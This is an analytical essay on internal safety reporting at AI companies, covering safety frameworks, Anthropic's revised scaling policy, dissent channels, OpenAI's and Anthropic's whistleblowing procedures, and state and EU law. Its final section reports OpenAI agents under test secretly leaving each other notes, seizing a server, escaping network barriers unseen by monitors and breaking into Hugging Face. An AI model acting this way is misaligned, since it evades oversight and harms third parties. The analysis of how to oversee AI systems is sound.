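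If a framework has two levels of safeguards, leadership can fully commit to both, and the bias is 0.1, leadership does best by setting precaution at 0.26 below the line and 0.74 above it. Staff then report "above" whenever severity exceeds 0.4. The commitment cuts leadership's average loss to 0.026, from 0.031 in the free two-grade form, where the line settled at 0.3. The commitment works because leadership has agreed to slightly more precaution than it will want after reading the report. After a "below" report, for example, it would prefer a precaution of 0.20 instead of 0.26.

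Because the level of precaution jumps at the line, people have a strong reason to care which side a finding falls on. If the report's writer has a bias of −0.1, they will report everything between 0.4 and 0.6 as below the line. The writer might want only slightly less precaution than leadership does, but the framework has no level between 0.26 and 0.74.

A team can shade a result without falsifying any numbers by choosing which runs to report. Suppose the framework demands extra safeguards if a model breaks into a network in at least 7 of 40 attempts, and the model's true success rate is 15%. A single run of 40 attempts has a 39% chance of reaching that threshold. If a team does three runs, the chance falls to 6% if it reports only the lowest count and rises to 78% if it reports only the highest. To prevent this, a company can set the number of runs beforehand and require staff to report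 all of them.

More levels of safeguards would also help, because each jump between levels would be smaller. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a wide gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that trigger a pause. An evaluator can then report an early sign of danger without triggering a pause, and leadership has time to prepare before the stakes rise.

Published frameworks leave more to judgement than these examples suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mostly from other hazardous industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for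 major steps, including a pause in development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score implies. But a framework can help an evaluator mainly by letting her predict what her finding will lead to, and she can't predict that from "may consider".

### How Anthropic revised its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures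 fell behind.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected, so it often couldn't say whether a model had crossed one. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

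Anthropic also argued that one company can't meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its top standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that one company pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

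The new policy has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second list unilaterally, but it has promised to follow it where it can be confident that rivals are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets it will grade itself on and "not hard commitments".

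According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely see the change as a broken promise, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth much. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

The policy's record offers some support to both sides. Anthropic credits the old version with pushing it to build better filters against misuse and to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost, so the threshold did get leadership to act. But the company gave up the pledge before reaching the levels where keeping it would have cost much more. Alonso and Matouschek's leader behaves in roughly the same way, keeping her word on ordinary decisions but taking back authority when the stakes are high enough. In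 Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly and before the situation arose, and a promise to do something impossible wouldn't have stayed credible for long.

The new policy could improve or weaken internal reports. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's main project, so anyone who wanted to avoid a pause had a reason to dispute it. Under the new one, the finding leads to analysis and argument, so people have less reason to distort it, but they may also have less reason to work hard to establish it. The new policy also makes it easier for evaluators to say honestly that they can't tell, an answer that a yes-or-no trigger handles badly.

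Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and early July 2026. Frequent revisions don't necessarily weaken the rules, but an evaluator can't rely on a response that might change between her test and the model's release. A company could protect her and still revise its policy by applying the old rule to every model already under test. Stelling and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic does publish such a log.

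### Asking someone else as well

An executive finds it harder to ignore a warning when someone with different interests confirms it. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. When their biases are opposed, the decision-maker can learn the whole truth by letting the first expert rebut the second.

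Suppose the safety team has a bias of 0.1 and the product team a bias of −0.1. Both know that the severity is 0.6, and they report at the same time without conferring. Leadership believes them if they agree. If the safety team's figure is higher by less than 0.2, leadership adds 0.2 to the product team's figure. A safety team that says 0.7 then gets a precaution of 0.8, which is as far from the 0.7 it wants as an honest 0.6 would have been. If the product team says 0.5, it gets 0.7, which is worse for it than 0.6. Neither gains by lying. (Near the top of the scale, where adding 0.2 would go past 1, leadership subtracts 0.2 from the safety team's figure instead.)

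This arrangement is fragile because it treats every disagreement as a lie. Two honest teams with slightly different test results would trigger the penalty constantly. The theory also understates the value of a second safety team with the same leanings, because Krishna and Morgan's model assumes that experts never make mistakes. A second team can catch the mistakes that real evaluators make.

Companies can also get a second view from internal auditors, who check whether other departments follow the rules, or from a board committee that hears from staff directly. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Governance was the area where companies could improve most by adopting each other's best practices. The median company scored 20% on governance, while a framework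 that combined the best practices already in use would score 75%.

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company's executives for promotion, but their findings still need consequences. Homewood and colleagues set out three options for a company that fails a review of whether it follows its own framework. It can carry on as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The first option would give the board better information, but an evaluator would have little reason to think that telling the reviewer about a skipped test would get anyone to run it.

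Homewood and colleagues also discuss the security risk of letting outsiders in, citing a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce this risk by tracking which files reviewers open and limiting what each can see, but a reviewer who sees too little can't judge whether staff have left something out.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator could learn which tests staff had run, which would make results harder to withhold. She could also tell the board if a manager had softened a summary. Whether she does will depend on who pays her, who can remove her and whether she can reach the board without an executive's permission.

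### When the company pays the inspector

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long relied on a similar arrangement. It authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated. Its 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

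The survey measured what people perceived, and employees with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Still, a striking number of people with formal authority from a regulator felt vulnerable to their employer. Boeing had these figures two years before the first crash, so it had information about the problem.

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that prohibited managers from interfering with these employees and gave the regulator a say in choosing them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised their management and reduced the opportunities for interference, but that retaliation remained possible, particularly through pay and furlough rankings. An AI company that wants embedded evaluators to speak freely should therefore have no influence over their pay or next job.

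### Dissent that somebody has to answer

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in January 2003, NASA engineers suspected that a piece of foam had damaged its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures of the damage. Managers didn't obtain any, and the shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. Without the pictures, the engineers couldn't prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The board observed that they had to prove this, when managers would normally have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

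The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. The authority would have no responsibility for schedules or costs, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The version NASA eventually adopted gave engineering and safety officials their own reporting line to top leadership, separate from that of the managers running each project.

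This system faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. He judged that the main risk was to the vehicle, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if they found damage. The two officials accepted his decision and did not appeal. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

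The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. His decision differed from 2003 because the objection reached the person in charge without being softened, and he had to explain publicly why he was going ahead. An independent technical authority can bring about both without having the final say, but it can't stop a leader from listening carefully and then making a bad choice.

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can formally dispute a safety judgement by filing a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three reviews the case, and ideally its members know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the outcome. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this process the most instructive model for AI.

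Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should close until its owner showed it was safe. The panel disagreed, and the commission rejected his appeal in September 2014. He got a reasoned answer, but it took more than a year. An AI company that releases a major model every three months would have released about four more in that time.

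Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts two types of dissent channel. A reporting channel lets leaders know that someone disagrees but does little to oblige them to respond. A resolution channel requires the organisation to work through the dispute and try to reach agreement. She recommends resolution channels for AI because agencies tend to use them for technical disagreements. She also suggests letting a representative argue the case so that the employee can stay anonymous, since fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels.

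She offers no data on whether resolution channels lead to better decisions. The argument for them rests mostly on incentives. If leadership can close a case by noting that it has read the complaint, it can ignore a good warning as easily as a bad one. Requiring a panel to answer the substance in writing means leadership must at least find an argument, and a weak argument will be on record if something goes wrong.

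A reporting channel has more force if the company holds the release until the panel has answered. Suppose a ten-day wait does the company 2 units of harm, releasing a dangerous model does 100, and the panel always recognises a correct warning. Waiting is then worthwhile if more than one dissent in 50 is correct. A real panel will miss some dangers, so the share of correct dissents would have to be higher. Staff who want more delay than leadership does could also file weak objections to gain ten days. A company can limit this by giving the panel a strict deadline and requiring someone more senior to approve any extension.

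Leadership could also put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as the Columbia board's criticism implies. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes requiring technical teams to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, before each major step. A board of technical experts would then need a supermajority to let the project continue. An unanswered objection would leave the safety case incomplete, so the people who want to proceed would have to address it. But they would also write the safety case, which gives them a reason to understate the objection. The expert board should therefore hear it from the person who raised it, or from her representative.

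## What reporting arrangements do AI companies have, and what does the law require?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published procedures for raising safety concerns internally. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed little more than that they have a whistleblowing policy. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to give their risk staff an anonymous reporting channel, keep them updated on their reports, and pass the reports on to directors. Similar duties begin in Illinois in 2027.

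### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's policy of January 12, 2026 treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case. An investigator reports the findings to "the appropriate manager", and the two agree on an outcome. The company may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after some cases, including those about retaliation.

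For AI safety concerns, the policy recommends ordinary discussion first, because people need a lot of context to judge them. Employees who are uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline run by Compliance that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Employees can report anonymously through it, and Compliance can send them questions without learning who they are.

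Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadline for this review, though Compliance promises to tell the employee when the review ends. The policy mentions no conflict-of-interest check for safety concerns, even though people who know a model well enough to review a concern about it may have helped build it.

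The review examines whether the right people are deciding with enough information. This helps an evaluator whose suspicion was left out of a summary, because she can point to something the advisory group never saw. It helps much less if the group read her warning and rejected it. Under the policy, staff who dislike a decision should consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

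OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle reprisals, such as deliberately isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exclusion is reasonable because a person who raises a concern can also do poor work. But a manager could use it to defend a bad rating for an evaluator whose warning seemed to be a false alarm.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

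Anthropic has published a procedure for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, points out that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hasn't published.

At Anthropic, reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decides with the CEO whether a model's risk assessment is adequate. A complaint that an assessment broke the rules could therefore go to someone who approved it. Staff who don't trust the officer can report to the board instead. In an earlier version of the system, Daniela Amodei, a board member, handled these reports. She is also Anthropic's president, so she too had a stake in the model's release.

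Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. In the earlier version, current and former employees could write from a personal device and use a random password to log back in and exchange messages.

In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An engineer who notices a missing test but isn't sure the policy required it can now ask without accusing anyone.

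The procedure's main limitation is that it covers only breaches of the rules. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous even though Anthropic followed every rule has no breach to report. Version 3.0 also replaced some firm requirements with goals, which leaves fewer rules to break.

### What the other companies disclose

AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems. All six disclose that they have a policy, but AIWI counts only OpenAI's as public, and none publishes outcomes. The ratings measure only transparency, so an unpublished system could be better than OpenAI's, though people considering a job at that company couldn't check.

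| Channel | Who handles the report | Stake in the release | What the employee hears | Published data on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | None |
| OpenAI, AI safety | Compliance, with subject experts | Unclear for the experts | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline | None |
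| Anthropic, policy breaches | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board | Yes, the officer helps decide on deployment | Messages through the hotline, timing unclear | None |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |

AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The evaluation covers Google as a whole and provides little evidence about how its AI researchers raise safety concerns.

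Companies can publish figures on how much their reporting channels are used, as 54% of companies did in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms. A count of reports is hard to interpret alone, but AIWI suggests also publishing how many people left the company after reporting and how satisfied they were with the process. An evaluator could use those figures to better judge her own risk in reporting.

### When the company asks its staff

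A company can also ask staff for their views instead of waiting for reports. Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI research a model can automate, and it wrote in February 2026 that determining its models had not crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One way to make such an assessment is to survey the researchers who use a model most, which would also reach people who would never file a report.

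A company can skew a survey's result by following up only on unwelcome answers. Suppose 10 out of 20 researchers think the model has crossed the threshold and 10 think it hasn't, but two in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. The mistakes cancel out, so the survey still shows 10 on each side. If the company then asks only those who answered "yes" what they meant, the two who misread the question change their answer. The count becomes 8 "yes" to 12 "no", which is less accurate than the original result.

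Researchers may also learn that answering "yes" leads to an awkward conversation. To avoid both problems, the company could ask someone with no stake in the release to question people from both groups, and could publish the results from before and after.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to a guide by the research organisation METR (2026), the law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full.

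Large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Each month they must update the person who reported on the investigation and what they have done in response. They must share reports and responses with officers and directors "at least once each quarter", except that a report accusing an officer or director of wrongdoing doesn't go to that person.

The quarterly duty helps an evaluator whose manager would have softened her findings, because her report has to reach directors anyway. But it may reach them too late. If she reports a danger three weeks before a release, and the company schedules its quarterly briefings without regard to release dates, the chance that a briefing falls in that period is only about 23%. Her first monthly update could also arrive after the release.

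The law requires this process only for "covered employees", whom the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing risk. An engineer who trains models might not qualify. All employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, but only covered employees are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no rule.

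The danger also has to be severe. The statute requires a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, caused by a catastrophic risk. METR summarises the threshold as death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helps criminals empty a few hundred bank accounts would fall well below that threshold.

An evaluator can use the anonymous process if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates such a danger, but to claim protection from retaliation she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it. So she may be entitled to submit an honest hunch and still have trouble claiming protection if her manager works out who wrote it. Her test log would help her show reasonable cause, but her suspicion that a patient attacker could do much better than 6 successes in 40 would be harder to defend.

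Reporting a broken rule may be easier than reporting a dangerous model. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, quote the statute as requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a company commits to a test in its framework and then skips it, the company has broken the law, and an employee can report that without proving that the model is dangerous. The state can fine the company up to $1 million per violation. An employee has much less to report if the framework says only that the company "may consider" a test.

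The Labor Code also makes quiet retaliation easier to challenge. An employee who sues must show that her report more likely than not contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have treated her the same way without the report. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

In the earlier example, an employee who could prove 40% of reprisals reported when she thought the chance of retaliation was below 33%. If these rules let her prove 70%, she would report when she thought the chance was below 67%. The rules' true effect is unknown, and someone who sues can still be out of work for years.

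### How OpenAI's policy compares with the statute

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's revised policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

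AIWI also lists commitments that it thinks SB 53 requires and the policy lacks, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights, and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The statute does require the monthly updates and quarterly reports. It lets companies choose between an annual written notice and a permanent workplace display. It doesn't require a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and only bars the company from sharing a complaint with an officer or director accused in it.

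The law doesn't require this document to state these rules, so OpenAI may follow them all in practice. But an employee deciding whether to report will probably read the policy before the Labor Code. If she has an AI safety concern, she will find no promise of monthly updates, and she will read that the review is not a formal investigation. The statute requires updates on "the status of the large frontier developer's investigation", so there is evidently meant to be one.

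AIWI also raises concerns that go beyond California's requirements. The policy offers no appeal to employees who disagree with the outcome. It doesn't make clear how independent Compliance is from executives, and the promise not to reveal a person's identity without consent appears only in the appendix for the European Union. Without an appeal, an evaluator has to trust the first reviewer's judgement, including about whether the board needs to know.

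### What European law adds

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

Signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. According to METR, they might do this by letting staff challenge decisions about risk, keeping channels open for concerns, and giving risk staff independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly. The last item is unusual because it concerns the accuracy of reports as well as staff's ability to make them. METR presents these as examples, so companies have a lot of freedom in how they meet the commitment.

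Kodama and Chen quote the code's wording on retaliation as "not retaliating in any form" against people who give information about systemic risks "to competent authorities". This wording doesn't cover purely internal reports, such as an evaluator telling only her own leadership.

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers part of that gap. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". The protection began in August 2026, although some member states may be slow to implement it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The protection applies to reports of breaches of the law, so an evaluator would need to argue, for example, that the company had failed to assess a risk properly.

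European rules also give leadership a reason to respond quickly. According to OpenAI's appendix for the EU, staff who go to the press may have legal protection if they first reported internally or to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. Staff can also report directly to the AI Office. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A company that wants to hear about problems first should respond at least as quickly.

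Where someone works affects which rules protect her. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover only people whose employment contracts are under California law. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, outside California and the EU, and would usually have to rely on British whistleblowing law.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2027, large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's Labor Code already contains all three duties, although the law firm presents them as going beyond California's. New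 York's equivalent law, which takes effect on the same day, has no whistleblower provisions.

Illinois goes further on audits by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

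METR stresses that the audit covers procedure. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the reports the law requires, but doesn't assess whether its models are safe. An auditor could find that evaluators ran every promised test even if the evaluators privately thought the tests were too easy.

The audit could still improve internal reports, because a bad result is harder to hide when there is a reliable record of which tests staff ran. An auditor who compares the framework with the company's files would notice a missing test, so managers who expect that comparison have less to gain from asking an evaluator to skip one.

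The audit may not cover the reporting channel. METR quotes the law as limiting the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The whistleblower rules are elsewhere. But the text from the Illinois General Assembly requires frameworks to cover "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". If a company includes its channel for safety concerns among those practices, the auditor would have a reason to check whether it works as described, though a company might avoid that check by leaving the channel out.

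The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If the reports covered internal reporting channels, they could give outsiders their first independent evidence of how those channels work in practice.

### No federal law yet

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is meant to protect people who report AI dangers that existing laws don't cover. It had not become law by late January 2026, according to AIWI. METR's guide to the rules that bind AI developers, updated in July 2026, lists three state laws and the EU's rules but no federal statute.

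Existing federal law can discourage people from reporting internally. AIWI cites the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, under which the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't protect employees from retaliation for reporting inside the company unless they also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The ruling matters only for concerns that involve securities law, such as misleading investors about a model's safety. In those cases, though, a cautious lawyer would advise an employee to contact the SEC before or at the same time as her employer.

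AIWI also suggests that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation, citing research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure alone isn't enough to show that. If most people raise concerns with their employer first, they will make up most retaliation cases even if internal reporting is no riskier. Most people do seem to report internally first. According to the 2021 report of the SEC's whistleblower programme, three quarters of its award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

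### Do staff know about these channels and trust them?

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. It reports that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. In an anonymous survey it quotes, one person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". One former insider said the company automatically told managers when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

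AIWI doesn't report how many people it interviewed or surveyed, how it found them, or the results for each company. People who talk to a whistleblower organisation may also distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. The answers show that some staff have these worries, but not what share of them do.

A lack of known incidents is also a poor measure of trust. In its November 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since the summer edition of the assessment. That could be because employees were treated well, were afraid to speak up, or settled disputes privately.

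A company could measure awareness and trust with a short anonymous survey asking all staff whether they know where to take a safety concern, who they think would read it, and whether they would expect anyone to act on it. The question about who would read it has a correct answer, so the company could check whether staff understand the channel as well as whether they say they trust it. An outside organisation should run the survey, because staff who fear their employer may not admit it on a form their employer can read.

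## What happened to concerns raised inside AI companies?

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI in 2026, and several involve the July break-in at Hugging Face. In some, leadership heard a warning and went ahead anyway. In one, staff observations never reached the leaders who needed them. In another, OpenAI shelved a major model because of what its staff had found.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, left in 2024 and accused the company of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025). The same year, Sun Journal reported that a member of OpenAI's preparedness team said the company had fitted its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, which was enough time to finish them but "squeezed". OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners".

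### Two emails about monitoring

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported the exchange in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (New York Times, September 2026).

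In the full story, which DT Next carried, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes all security reports seriously and has internal channels for them, but also recognises "a need to move faster".

The emails concerned part of what later failed. The barriers meant to keep the models off the internet failed, and so did the monitoring that should have caught the models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than on research tests like these. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came eight days after the break-in began.

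That is strong support for the two employees, because it comes from the company they criticised. But OpenAI built the new monitoring after it knew what to look for, and nobody has published the emails, so the employees may have had weaker monitoring in mind. Staff had also asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The Times story doesn't say whether this was the software that the models exploited.

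Four other insiders described a similar problem to Reuters, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*. They said OpenAI runs many tests at once and that these sometimes produce more data than its monitoring can handle. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) can't show whether executives should have listened, because it concentrates on what the models did between July 7 and July 13. It does not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents during training.

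The two employees sent their warning to people with the power to act, so the failure came after those people received it. The reply was about the schedule, so we can't tell whether the executives doubted the danger or accepted it but put the release date first. The monitoring that OpenAI later added was also expensive, and an executive whose only evidence was an email might well have hesitated to approve the expense.

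The reporters saw some of the messages, which is better evidence than anyone's memory of them. They relied on two anonymous employees for what happened next. Their newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI describe a similar reception. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, said that his team's report stalled in the official programme until he wrote to friends at the company and to its head of security, who were all responsive. When another group showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems, the head of security wrote that it was "pretty sad" the group had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, but an employee who saw the first message might well hesitate to bring him bad news.

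### Warning signs that stopped halfway

According to OpenAI's technical report, other staff noticed before the break-in that the models under test had found a way to leave each other notes on an internal server, which OpenAI calls a message board. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had intended to keep them apart.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
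|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to agents in a hacking test, who are using the board and moving through the network. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After the server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
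| July 7 | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect it with the break-in |

When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. Responders failed to pass the information up, but this could have happened without anyone hiding anything. The on-call staff had judged that the test could continue, and people who think a finding is minor have little reason to take it to their bosses.

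It is also a documented case of staff underestimating the danger. The running example assumes that staff don't make such mistakes, but a company whose staff reported with perfect honesty would still have had the same problem on June 27.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed and failed to act on several signs. In milder terms, OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The test was meant to measure how well models could hack, so at the time an alarm about suspicious network activity may have looked like the test working as planned.

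OpenAI has since changed its policy so that responders should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, which is where the Columbia board thought it belonged at NASA. Responders can also now end an experiment without first having to convince an executive.

The new arrangements were soon tested when an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access on September 20. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The response was far quicker than in July but still took well over half an hour.

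This account comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing details, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, but OpenAI chose what to include. The technical report is meant to cover technical lessons. OpenAI says it is still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, which is what matters most for this section.

### Security warnings that had to wait

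Staff also warned OpenAI for years about ordinary security problems. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* relays a November 2026 Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had told executives and the board that too many people could read internal documents and that the company didn't check some of its software tools carefully enough. Engineers with access to one shared store of code could look up technical details of projects unrelated to their work.

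One of the earliest known warnings came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who feared in 2023 that the Chinese government could get hold of OpenAI's technology. According to his account, retold in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about this and shared it with the board after a major security incident.

In August 2026, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. The concerns had reached the top of the company long before then, but the move came just after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in may therefore have prompted a change that years of reports had not.

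A more charitable explanation is that broad access to documents became more dangerous once AI agents could search thousands of them quickly. Leadership could have been right to tolerate the risk in 2023, even if doing so was wrong by 2026. An early warning can look like a false alarm for years, and the person who gave it may have left by the time it becomes urgent.

OpenAI says its most sensitive projects are kept in separate systems with restricted access, and the shared code doesn't include the numerical parameters that make its models work. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how specific their warnings were. Leaders can easily agree with a general warning, such as "too many people have access," and still postpone acting on it.

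### A finding that stopped a release

In September 2026, findings from OpenAI's own tests did change a major decision. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it shelved the release on September 28, one day before its annual developer conference.

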